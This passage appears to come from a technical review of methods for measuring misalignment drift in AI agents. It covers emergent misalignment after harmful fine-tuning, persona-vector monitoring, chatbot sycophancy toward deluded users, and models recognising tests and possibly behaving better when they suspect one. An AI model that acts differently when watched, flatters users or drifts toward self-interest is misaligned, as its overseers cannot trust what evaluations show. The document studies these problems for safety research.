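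Qwen's limit is lowest with reasoning on because it then gives the aligned answer about 95 percent of the time, so its answers vary little. But this leaves almost no room to record an improvement. When another grader scored the control's answers from 1 to 7, 97 percent got a 7. Kaplan recommends using questions on which the model initially scores away from both ends of the scale.

Measuring drift in rare behaviours takes far more data. Published rates of misalignment after fine-tuning are often below 1 percent, and telling a rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

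Anyone reporting "no drift" should also give the largest drift the test could have missed. At a dose of 25 percent with reasoning off, Kaplan measured a fall of 4.7 points on self-interest, too small to distinguish from zero, but the 90 percent interval extends to a fall of 9.2 points. If a simulation and a deployment both "show no drift" on tests this coarse, their agreement is only weak evidence that the simulation matches the deployment.

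### Observing both sides in the same way

*The virtual ecologist approach* (Zurell, Berger and colleagues, 2010) describes the general method behind the virtual traps in the vole model. The researcher simulates both the organisms and an observer who collects data on them, then analyses those data and compares the result with the truth, which is fully known in a simulation.

To compare drift, the simulated agent must go through the same measurement as the deployed one, with the same number of the same probes, the same gaps, and the same spacing once the speed-up factor has converted laboratory activity into deployment time. Gallagher and colleagues warn that significance tests can otherwise mislead, because their results depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference.

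Suppose a simulation exactly copies the forty-week deployment from the earlier example. Laboratory probes that can detect drift of 3 points or more first reveal it in week 9, while deployment probes that can detect only 11 points or more reveal it in week 13. If the operator also probes only every fourth week, the week 12 probe misses the drift, which is then 10.8 points, and the first detection comes in week 16. The apparent onsets are then seven weeks apart, even though the drift curves are identical. The remedy is to thin the laboratory data until they are as sparse as the deployment's before comparing the two.

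Measuring can also disturb what is measured. Surveying grasshoppers too often scares them into moving, so biologists overestimate how much they move. Similarly, an agent that records its work also records the probes, unless the researcher questions a copy of the agent, as Ding and colleagues did. If the deployment's operator did not question a copy, the simulation should not either.

### Drift that disappeared when the model reasoned

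Kaplan's main result is about a setting that researchers could easily overlook. The table shows self-interest drift in percentage points relative to the control, and the last row gives an internal reading of Qwen.

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
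| Llama | not run | not run | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen, internal reading of power-seeking, as a share of its full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the harmful training seemed to have little effect on Qwen until harmful examples made up nearly all of the data. With reasoning off, the same weights had drifted by 30 points when harmful examples made up 75 percent of the data. On medical questions that Kaplan had kept out of the training, the 75 percent version gave harmful answers 2 percent of the time with reasoning and 42 percent of the time without it.

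In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one) cut the drift at the 75 percent dose from 21 points to 5, although the model had usually not finished reasoning by then. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or of one repeated sentence. Drift was about 15 points with this filler, 23 with nothing before the answer, and 5 with the model's own reasoning. The effect of the filler is uncertain, because only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning showed a difference clearly different from zero.

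Reasoning does not seem to have helped the model hide bad intentions. The 75 percent version reached a misaligned position in its reasoning and then gave an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also restore some of the influence of its original safety training. The ceiling explains part of the effect, but it could not account for 30 points.

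The simulation and the deployment must therefore use the same reasoning setting. Developers often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save money, and a laboratory that has to simulate months of work has a strong incentive to do the same. If the deployed agent reasons and the simulated one does not, the simulation can show a large drift where users see none. If the operator changes the setting during the deployment, drift can suddenly appear or vanish with no change in the weights, and observers could mistake its disappearance for recovery.

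The setting also includes how unfinished answers are handled. The trained versions of Qwen often ran out of tokens before answering, and Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. A later experiment suggested that the longest deliberations contain more of the drift, so discarding them probably hid some of it.

These results come from fine-tuning two small models, whereas a deployed agent often drifts with its weights frozen. In an experiment closer to that case, Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the prompt, written as if Qwen, without fine-tuning, had given the answers. The model's self-interest score differed by less than 1 point from its score after 100 correct exchanges, and it gave no harmful medical answers. However, it used up its reasoning allowance on 55 of 790 probes, compared with none after correct exchanges. Kaplan ran this experiment only with reasoning on,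 so the context may have shifted the model in a way that its answers did not reveal.

### Internal readings

The measurement in the last row of the table uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can average the activations while a model displays a trait, average them while it displays the opposite, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations, often called a persona vector. They then measure how far the model moves along it.

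Kaplan used published code from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They extract directions for seven traits, among them honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At each checkpoint $k$ of the training, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations into $\bar{h}^{(k)}$. The drift along trait $t$, whose direction is $d_t$, is

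$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}\right) \cdot d_t.$$

On Qwen, the power-seeking reading rose steadily with the dose and roughly matched the behaviour with reasoning off. Internal readings can therefore reveal drift that is absent from the answers, but they are much worse at showing what kind it is. Correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading a long way without making Qwen more self-interested, and the harmful answers added only about half that distance. Kaplan also found that two training runs on the same data could differ by about a fifth of the full shift on some traits. Resampling the prompts changed the readings by only 1 to 3 percent, so error bars based on the prompts alone are far too narrow.

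Internal readings can also track drift within a single conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters and computed the direction that separates the default assistant from the average character. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature moved them away from it. Ding and colleagues, however, found drift in long coding sessions, mainly in how models describe themselves and in their tone, so a stable reading in ordinary coding conversations doesn't guarantee stability over thousands of steps.

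Many deployed models are closed, so outsiders cannot take internal readings from them. Internal readings from a simulated agent cannot replace the missing field data, because the simulation and the field would then be measured with different instruments. Those readings can still reveal changes in the simulated agent that its answers do not show.

### Direction as a list of changes

A researcher has to record the direction of drift as a list of changes, one for each behaviour, because a single score can miss even a large drift. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour and found that the overall share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise. But self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the evidence for the second change was borderline. The largest of seven measured changes tends to be an overestimate, so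 Kaplan wrote new questions for both behaviours. With these, self-interest fell by 12 points.

Averaging changes across behaviours can dilute them, and it can also cancel them out. Suppose that after six months an agent agrees with mistaken users 8 points more often, asks for permission 8 points less often and refuses harmful requests as often as before. The changes are +8, −8 and 0, which average 0. A simulation that produces changes of −8, +8 and 0 has the same average but gets the direction of both changes wrong.

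Before comparing lists, the researcher divides each change by its noise:

$$z_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{s_i},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in behaviour $i$ and $s_i$ is its standard error, estimated from repeated samples. A change of 8 points with a noise of 2 becomes 4. With a noise of 8 it becomes 1, which could easily be chance. Both lists should use the same noise figures, normally those of the deployment, because its data are usually the poorer. Otherwise a behaviour that the laboratory happened to measure very precisely would dominate the simulated list and tilt its direction.

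The simplest comparison counts matching signs. If five behaviours move independently and each is equally likely to go up or down, all five signs match by chance 1 time in 32 ($0.5^5$), or about 3 percent. At least four match 6 times in 32, or about 19 percent, so a single mismatch greatly weakens the evidence.

Real behaviours rarely move independently. Nghiem and colleagues found that one combination of their seven traits, in which harmlessness and helpfulness fall while power-seeking rises, explained 78.6 percent of the variation between training runs. If five behaviours always move together, all five signs will match by chance half the time, so the researcher has in effect tested one behaviour five times. When a behaviour has barely moved, the sign of the change is also random, so it is better to record a change smaller than about two noise units as "no detectable change".

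Cosine similarity takes the sizes into account. For a simulated list $z^S$ and a deployment list $z^D$,

$$\cos = \frac{\sum_i z_i^S z_i^D}{\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i^S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i^D)^2}}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the changes are in the same proportions, 0 when the lists are unrelated and −1 when every change is reversed. Two random directions in five dimensions have a cosine above 0.8 about once in 36 times, so requiring 0.8 is about as strict as requiring five matching signs. The cosine deliberately ignores the total amount of drift, which the rate and saturation signatures cover, but this makes it unstable when one side has hardly drifted. Nghiem and colleagues saw this instability in a training run that left the model almost unchanged.

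Sign agreement and cosine similarity can give different pictures, so both are worth reporting. On the 1-to-7 scale, Kaplan's 75 percent dose changed Llama by −1.28 on self-interest, +0.12 on oversight and −1.03 on harmful requests. For Qwen without reasoning, the changes were −1.74, −0.47 and −1.43. One sign in three differs, but the cosine is 0.96 because Llama's oversight score hardly moved. The cosine can also stay high despite many sign differences when one change is much larger than the rest. The lists (−10, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (−10, −1, −1, −1, −1) disagree on four signs out of five but have a cosine of 0.92.

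Even a close match in direction is weak evidence about what caused the drift. Nghiem and colleagues found that in Llama and Gemma (another small open model), harmless training on mathematics moved the internal readings in practically the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, and only the size of the shift differed.

### A deployed ChatGPT model two months apart

Field measurements of direction are scarce. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides one, from a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The study used 14 opening messages, and another model played a trusting user for 20 turns. Graders then scored four positive behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four negative ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

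The benchmark's creators ran these 14 openings on OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest in mid-August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues repeated them in early October under the same model name. In August the model displayed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but in October the AI grader found more positive behaviour than negative, by a similar factor. The human graders, who scored only the October conversations, gave averages of 5.05 positive and 1.95 negative per turn, a factor of 2.6. ChatGPT-4o, tested both times, stayed about the same. It serves as a rough control, since a change in the procedure or the grader should have affected both models.

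OpenAI can attach the name gpt-5-chat-latest to a newer version without notice, so an update is the likely cause. Each conversation started afresh, which rules out an effect of accumulated history. The study therefore provides little evidence about how agents change as they accumulate history, but it does show that a long deployment can include a reversal that no simulation with a fixed model could reproduce. Measurements on two dates are enough to establish the direction of the change, but not when it began or how fast it went.

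The same study shows why the access route has to be considered part of the measurement. Researchers usually test models through the programming interface (API), while most people use the chat website. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 both ways. Here the API represents the laboratory, the website represents the field, and the difference between the two models is the change to be measured. The last two columns show each change divided by its noise on the website, calculated from the published standard errors.

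| Behaviour | Change, API | Change, website | API ÷ noise | Website ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | +1.49 | +0.39 | +5.0 | +1.3 |
| Delusion reinforcement | −5.57 | −2.51 | −7.4 | −3.3 |
| Escalation | −2.90 | −1.45 | −6.8 | −3.4 |
| Harmful advice | −1.06 | −0.30 | −5.6 | −1.6 |
| Help referral | +1.48 | +0.04 | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Pushback | +0.57 | +0.13 | +3.1 | +0.7 |
| Redirection | +1.22 | +0.27 | +3.8 | +0.8 |
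| Sycophancy | −1.21 | −0.88 | −4.0 | −2.9 |

All eight signs match and the cosine is 0.92, so the API reproduces the direction of the drift, but it overstates the amount by a factor of about 2.4. The eight matches are weaker evidence than they appear, because only delusion reinforcement, escalation and sycophancy changed by more than two noise units on the website, and these three probably rise and fall together.

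On the website, the two models suggest outside help about equally often, but at different points in the conversation. ChatGPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and less often later, while ChatGPT-5 started at a low rate that rose towards the end. A laboratory study that sampled only early turns could therefore find that help referral fell from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5, while a field study of late turns found that it rose.

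Some behaviours are also too vague to include in the list. The two human graders' scores correlated at 0.68 for help referral but only 0.09 for harmful advice, so a change in the harmful advice score could reflect who did the grading as much as what the model did.

### Awareness of being tested

A model may behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

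A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily change its behaviour in response. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it can diverge substantially, based on experiments on 37 open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test and deployment prompts in all six models it examined, but this does not establish that the distinction affects behaviour. Researchers have tried to prove such an effect by altering the activations linked to awareness and observing changes in refusals. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues that awareness and refusal overlap inside the network, so the alteration may act on refusal directly.

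Test recognition would do little harm to drift measurements if its effect stayed constant during the run. If a model refuses 10 points more often whenever it notices a test, and notices equally often at the beginning and end, the extra refusals cancel when the two are compared. But if recognition grows during the run, for instance because the generated tasks start to repeat, the simulated agent would seem to become more cautious even though the deployed one would not.

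Two AI judges rated Kaplan's probes 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like a test drifted no more or less than answers to the others. Qwen mentioned testing in its reasoning most often, on 75 percent of probes, when the prompt contained 100 harmful exchanges. Kaplan found no drift in that condition and takes this as a sign that awareness of being tested did not produce the drift measured elsewhere. Another possibility is that Qwen behaved well with the harmful exchanges in its prompt because it suspected a test.

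Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real traffic, and far more often in traditional evaluations. But a replayed transcript keeps the style of the model that wrote it. According to Li and colleagues, that model's identity accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like real transcripts seemed, and the effect remained when another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. They recommend using transcripts from the same family as the model being tested.

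Researchers can also add to the list of behaviours how often the agent mentions being tested, in both the simulation and the deployment. If this rate climbs from 5 to 40 percent during the simulation but stays at 5 percent in the deployment, a match on the other behaviours deserves much less trust.

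## Onset, rate and saturation

Onset, rate and saturation describe how drift develops over time, so a researcher has to estimate them by fitting a curve to a series of measurements.

### A simple drift curve

A useful starting model has no drift before an onset $t_0$, followed by a rise that slows as it approaches a final level $D$:

$$d(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < t_0 \\ D\left(1 - e^{-k(t-t_0)}\right) & t \ge t_0 \end{cases}$$

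The constant $k$ sets how quickly drift approaches $D$. Drift grows fastest immediately after onset, at $kD$ per unit of time. The remaining distance to $D$ halves with every half-time of $\ln 2/k$, or about $0.693/k$.

In an invented deployment, drift has its onset in week 12, a half-time of 5.5 weeks and a final level of 40 percentage points. Then $k$ is 0.126 per week and the initial rate is 5 points per week. Drift reaches 20 points in the middle of week 17, 30 points in week 23 and 35 points in the middle of week 28.

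The half-time is the better measure of rate when saturation is compared separately. A simulation that saturates at only 20 points, but twice as quickly, has the same initial rate of 5 points per week, so comparing initial rates alone would miss the differences in both saturation and speed.

The same curve follows from a model in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which concerns agents that operate under enforced rules:

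$$dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant push away from the intended behaviour, $\gamma$ is the strength of the correction and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. Starting from zero, average drift approaches $\alpha/\gamma$ with a rate constant of $\gamma$. Doubling $\gamma$ therefore halves both the final level and the half-time, while the initial rate stays at $\alpha$. Individual readings keep scattering around the final level with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{2\gamma}$, so a plateau in real data appears as a band of values.

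Some drift follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, and the simulated drift in Rath speeds up over several hundred interactions. The simple curve can't represent either pattern, so fitting it to such data produces three precise but meaningless numbers.

### Finding the onset

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) formally defines onset for a single task. Before step $d$, the agent's actions match at least one correct way of doing the task. From step $d$ on, no correct way matches all of them. The agent may still return to correct behaviour for a while, for instance by happening to call the right tool, and then drift again. A single reading, good or bad, is therefore not enough to determine whether onset has occurred.

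Change-point detection is the statistical search for the moment at which a series of readings starts to behave differently. A standard method, the cumulative sum, adds up small excesses until they are too large to be chance. Let $z_t$ be the measured drift in week $t$ divided by its standard error. Then

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5),$$

and the method raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 each week keeps the sum near zero as long as nothing has changed.

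Suppose the readings in the invented deployment have a standard error of 3 points. Ignoring random error, drift in weeks 13, 14 and 15 is 4.7, 8.9 and 12.6 points. The sum rises to 1.1, 3.6 and then 7.2, which triggers the alarm in week 15. The estimated onset is week 12, the last week in which the sum was zero. Comparisons between simulation and deployment should use this estimate, because the delay before the alarm depends on the noise and on how often the researcher measures.

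If the errors are independent and normally distributed, these settings give a false alarm about once in 900 readings, compared with once in 20 for a separate 5 percent test every week. The errors may not be independent if the agent has a memory, since one odd answer can influence its answers for the next few weeks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests looking for a change in how each reading depends on earlier ones, and allowing for behaviour that keeps changing after the change point. Researchers can also limit false alarms by running the same detector on control agents and raising the alarm level until the alarm rarely goes off.

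After a run ends, the researcher can also fit the whole curve with each possible onset and keep the one with the smallest squared error. Onsets that fit almost as well form a range, and reporting that range, such as "week 10 to week 14", is more honest than reporting only "week 12".

The point at which drift crosses a fixed threshold is a poor measure of when drift begins. Rath reports a median onset of 73 interactions, with half of the simulated workflows between 52 and 114, but defines onset as the point at which a stability index falls below 0.85. An index that started at 1 and fell from the first interaction at Rath's early rate of 0.08 per 50 interactions would cross that threshold after about 94 interactions. The reported median is therefore compatible with drift that began at the first interaction.

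No method can date an onset while drift is still below the detection limit. Kaplan reviews several studies of changes in deployed models and finds that none states the resolution of its measurement.

### Choosing between a line, a plateau and a jump

After estimating the onset, the researcher compares three curves.

| Shape | Drift after onset | Fitted quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $r(t - t_0)$ | $t_0$, $r$ |
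| Saturating | $D(1 - e^{-k(t-t_0)})$ | $t_0$, $D$, $k$ |
| Abrupt | $D$ | $t_0$, $D$ |

The saturating curve always fits at least as well as the others, because it turns into a jump when $k$ is very large and into a straight line when $k$ is very small and $D$ very large. The comparison has to charge for this flexibility. A common way is the Akaike information criterion,

$$\mathrm{AIC} = n \ln(\mathrm{RSS}/n) + 2p,$$

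where $n$ is the number of readings, RSS is the sum of squared errors and $p$ is the number of fitted quantities. The curve with the lowest value wins. With 40 readings, the third quantity has to reduce the squared error by about 5 percent to be worth including.

An operator needs readings taken during the rise to tell a fast saturating curve from a jump. If the half-time is one week and the operator measures every four weeks, a rise that begins just after one reading is 94 percent complete by the next. The operator can then conclude only that the rise was faster than four weeks.

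### Missed beginnings and false plateaus

Drift may already be present at the first measurement. Suppose the operator of the invented deployment starts measuring in week 16 and treats that week as the baseline. The agent has already drifted by 15.8 points, so the operator sees only the remaining 24.2. The estimated half-time is still 5.5 weeks, because the rest of an exponential curve has the same half-time as the whole. But the estimated final level is 40 percent too low, and the operator cannot tell when the drift began. Using a fresh copy of the agent as a control would reveal the missing 15.8 points, but not the onset date.

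Early onset is common enough to affect validation. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, drift began immediately, began later or never appeared, depending on the model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on flawed medical or mathematical answers and scored it every two training steps. The score for invented facts had already risen at step 2, the first checkpoint. The correct record of onset in such a case is "at or before the first measurement". This is only an upper bound on the onset time, so a simulation cannot be matched to it exactly.

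A run can also end too early to show whether drift levels off. Over the first half-time after onset, the saturating curve in the example stays within 1.7 points of a straight line joining the ends of that stretch, well within the noise of 3 points. Over three half-times, the largest gap grows to 8.6 points, which is enough to make the bend visible. A run that covers one half-time therefore gives a rate but little information about saturation.

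Drift can also resume after a flat stretch. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restricts certain internal features of a model during fine-tuning to prevent broad misalignment. This works well for one pass through the training data, but misalignment eventually returns when training continues.

A lack of significant growth is not enough to show that drift has reached a plateau. Suppose that drift in the last ten weeks grew by 0.1 points per week, with a standard error of 0.3. That is far from significant, but the 95 percent interval extends to 0.69 points per week, or 36 points in a year. To claim saturation, the researcher should state the smallest growth rate that would matter over the period of interest and show that the whole interval lies below it.

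A third kind of plateau occurs when a score nears the top of its scale. In the medical runs of Park and colleagues, the score for invented facts peaked near 95 out of 100. It had little room to rise further, so its levelling off is weak evidence about the model. The score for malicious behaviour peaked at about 40, so the scale did not limit it.

Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of bad answers to good ones, can show change near the end of a scale. If the share of bad answers goes from 80 to 90 to 95 to 97.5 percent, each increase is half the one before, which looks like saturation. But the odds go from 4 to 9 to 19 to 39, roughly doubling each time. Near the limit, these figures depend on a handful of good answers, so harder probes are better if the researcher can still add them.

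An internal measure of drift can level off while behaviour is still changing. Nghiem and colleagues took readings every ten steps. When they trained all of a model's weights, the size of its internal drift had levelled off by step 10 in all four models, and after that it no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed. When they trained only a small set of added weights, the size of the drift remained informative.

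### Averages over many agents

A group's average can rise smoothly even though no agent in it changes smoothly. For example, a large group of agents might be stable until week 12, after which each agent that has not yet drifted has a 12 percent chance per week of jumping straight to 40 points. The group average would follow the invented deployment's curve, with a half-time of 5.5 weeks and a final level of 40. In this case the constant $k$ measures the risk of a jump, and an operator watching one agent would see no drift for weeks and then the full drift at once.

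Psychologists know this problem from studying learning. *Slow or sudden* traces objections to group averages to Krechevsky in the 1930s and argues that averaging hides how quickly many animals go from naive to expert. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites Estes's warning that infinitely many different sets of individual curves can produce the same average curve, and it includes its authors' own earlier work among the examples of the mistake. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* fitted a separate curve for each of 20 rodents and found that most transitions took 10 to 20 trials, while some took hardly more than one.

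Averaging can also make it look as if there is a process that most individuals lack. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, trainees tied a surgical knot 69 times in a row. Most individual curves fitted a single exponential, but the average curves for all three groups fitted a combination of a fast and a slow exponential. Someone who saw only the averages might have inferred two kinds of learning.

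The remedy is to fit each agent separately and report the spread of onsets and half-times. A quick check is to look at the individual agents when the average is halfway up. In the example, gradual drift would put all of them near 20 points, while abrupt drift would put half near 0 and half near 40. Another option is to align the curves at their onsets before averaging. This needs a control, because aligning curves of pure noise at their largest upward steps also produces a large jump in the average.

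The median time to drift should include agents that never drift during the run. Suppose that six of ten agents drift, in weeks 5, 8, 12, 15, 20 and 30, and that four are still stable when the run ends in week 40. The median of the six is 13.5 weeks, but half of all ten have not drifted until week 20. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, measured this error in small transformers that acquire an ability suddenly after a random wait. Leaving out the runs that had not changed underestimated the median wait by 15 to 19 percent, which Dong confirmed by running those conditions for twice as long. The experiments concern abilities rather than misalignment, but the statistics are the same.

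If the field data come from one agent and the laboratory data from fifty, the field agent's curve should be compared with the fifty individual curves rather than with their average, which may resemble none of them.

### The speed-up factor

A laboratory curve is measured in sessions or steps and a deployment curve in weeks. The speed-up factor $s$ converts one into the other. If it is constant,

$$t_0^{\text{lab}} = s\,t_0^{\text{dep}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad h^{\text{lab}} = s\,h^{\text{dep}},$$

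where $h$ is the half-time. The final level $D$ stays the same, since stretching the time axis does not change a curve's height.

The invented deployment has an onset of 12 weeks and a half-time of 5.5 weeks, so its onset lasts 2.2 half-times. The table compares it with two laboratory runs.

| Run | Onset | Half-time | Factor from onset | Factor from half-time | Onset ÷ half-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
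| A | 30 sessions | 13.9 sessions | 2.5 per week | 2.5 per week | 2.2 |
| B | 30 sessions | 40 sessions | 2.5 per week | 7.3 per week | 0.75 |

A single factor of about 2.5 sessions per week fits Run A, but no single factor fits Run B. At 2.5 sessions per week, Run B's half-time would be 16 weeks instead of 5.5. At 7.3 sessions per week, its onset would come in week 4 instead of week 12. A compromise of 4.3 sessions per week puts the onset in week 7 and the half-time at 9.4 weeks, both wrong by a factor of 1.7.

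The test can reject run B only if the field data are precise enough. If the deployment's onset lies between 10 and 14 weeks and its half-time between 4 and 8, run B needs a factor of 2.1 to 3.0 for the onset and 5 to 10 for the half-time. These ranges do not overlap, so the test rejects run B. If the half-time were known only to lie between 3 and 15 weeks, the ranges would overlap and run B would pass.

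If the factor is estimated from the curves, it can always be chosen to make either the onset or the half-time agree, so only the ratio between the two remains as a test. Run A's agreement on both timings therefore counts as only one match. If drift is already present at the first measurement in both the simulation and the deployment, there is no ratio to compare. The factor can then be chosen to make the half-times agree, so any saturating run matches the deployment's timing.

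Researchers can keep both tests by fixing the factor beforehand. If the operator's logs show 2.5 sessions per week, run A has to predict both the onset and the half-time using that number. If the logs show ten sessions per week and the curves fit only at 2.5, one laboratory session produces as much drift as four real ones. The laboratory sessions may be longer or more provocative, which researchers can check.

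The factor may also change over time. Suppose the deployed agent had one session per week during a twelve-week trial and five per week afterwards. Its onset then came after 12 sessions and its half-time was 27.5 sessions, so the ratio of onset to half-time is 0.44 instead of 2.2. Run A no longer fits, although the deployment's weekly curve is unchanged. Plotting the deployment against its cumulative session count solves this problem.

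Counting sessions doesn't help with drift caused by software updates, which follow the calendar. Training steps aren't comparable across training methods. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models became misaligned in far fewer steps when they learned from example answers than when they learned from rewards for their own answers.

If the factor can vary freely, rescaling time can turn any steadily rising curve into any other that ends at the same height, so a match between the curves would not test the simulation. Every change in the factor therefore needs a reason from the logs, such as a recorded increase in use, and not from the drift curve itself.

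### Evidence for plateaus in conversation

*Drift No More?* reports that drift in conversation settles at an equilibrium. In one experiment, open models spent eight turns rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user pushed for an increasingly conversational style. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. The study measured divergence as the distance between each model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1.

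To test for a force that pulls divergence back, the study relates each turn's change to the current level:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}.$$

A negative $b$ means that high values tend to fall, and the equilibrium is $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, $a$ is 15.5 and $b$ is −1.05, which gives an equilibrium of 14.8.

But pure noise around a constant level gives nearly the same result. If every $D_t$ is an independent draw with variance $\sigma^2$, the change from one turn to the next has variance $2\sigma^2$ and a covariance of $-\sigma^2$ with $D_t$, so the expected slope is −1 and the regression explains half the variation. The published slopes without reminders are −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B, and the regression explains 49 percent of the variation for both. Llama 3.1 8B has a steeper slope, −1.43, but eight turns provide only seven changes to fit.

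These results are good evidence against explosive growth over eight or ten turns. They show no gradual approach to a plateau, which would need a slope between −1 and 0. A constant gap between Llama and GPT-4.1 from the first turn may be an ordinary difference between the models rather than drift. Slow growth could also have gone undetected. The noise for Llama 3.1 70B has a standard deviation of 4.3, so the standard error of a straight-line trend over eight turns is about 0.66 per turn. Growth of 1 per turn would be hard to distinguish from zero, but it would double the divergence in about 15 turns.

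The equilibrium level is also uncertain. The study reports in one place that GPT-4.1's divergence from itself is below 0.05, but its plots and regressions for the rewriting task give an equilibrium of 0.7 or 1.8.

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied much longer runs in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They let groups of three model instances talk freely for 1,000 rounds, with three runs for each of five models, and measured how far the conversation's meaning had moved from its first ten rounds. The measure was one minus the cosine similarity of numerical representations of the text. This distance rose early, and then its growth slowed. It averaged 0.192 over the last 500 rounds, far below the maximum. A single model that kept reading its own output showed the same pattern.

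Kong and colleagues also tried to predict each plateau by fitting an exponential curve to the first 50 rounds. The average error was 0.060, almost a third of the plateau level. The plateaus' standard deviation was only 0.056, so guessing their average every time would probably have been slightly more accurate. That average isn't known after 50 rounds, but the result is still a reason not to infer a final level from the start of a curve. Another limitation is that the measure tracks what the models talk about, which can stay the same while the agents' willingness to obey instructions changes.

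Drift may begin quickly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most. That would explain a plateau, but not how long the model takes to reach it.

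### Sudden misalignment during fine-tuning

The clearest reports of abrupt drift come from studies of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes some models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites several studies in which models stayed stable for a number of training steps and then failed rapidly.

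Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the onset in 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and a control on secure code, and about every five steps they compared how the two completed 240 unfinished sentences. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. By then the model had learned 93 percent of the coding task, so task performance did not predict the increase.

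Broad misalignment appeared in seven combinations of model and random seed. The last checkpoint without a significant difference from the control was step 8 in two of them, and steps 12, 24, 28, 32 and 36 in the others. If every run jumped immediately after that checkpoint, 29 percent would be misaligned at step 10, 43 percent at step 20, 71 percent at step 30 and all at step 40, so their average would look like steady growth. Even for two runs of the same model, Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant difference was step 12 in one and step 24 in the other. A single simulated run is therefore weak evidence about when a deployed copy will change.

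The safe checkpoint marks a detection limit as well as a point in training, since a small difference may have existed before it became significant. Onset also varied with the subject of the training. Misalignment appeared after 39 percent of the task learning on average with reckless medical advice, compared with 93 percent with insecure code.

Training GPT-4o at about 3 percent of the default learning rate reduced its misalignment by 76.5 percent while preserving 97.7 percent of its coding performance. Schreiber and Goldstein could not tell whether the lower rate only slowed the model's progress along the same path or led it down a different one, because OpenAI's service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints.

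Park and colleagues measured more often and found that the rise is sudden or gradual depending on the time scale. In the medical runs, malicious behaviour began at steps 14 to 16 and reached 31 or 47 points out of 100 by step 20, depending on how harmful the training data were. Those few steps are about 1 percent of the training, but checkpoints taken every two steps show a climb within them. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* accordingly describes misalignment as evolving gradually, with invented facts as an early warning. In the mathematics runs, malicious behaviour had a nominal onset at steps 160 to 186 but never reached 1 point, so the onset step is of little use without the size of the rise.

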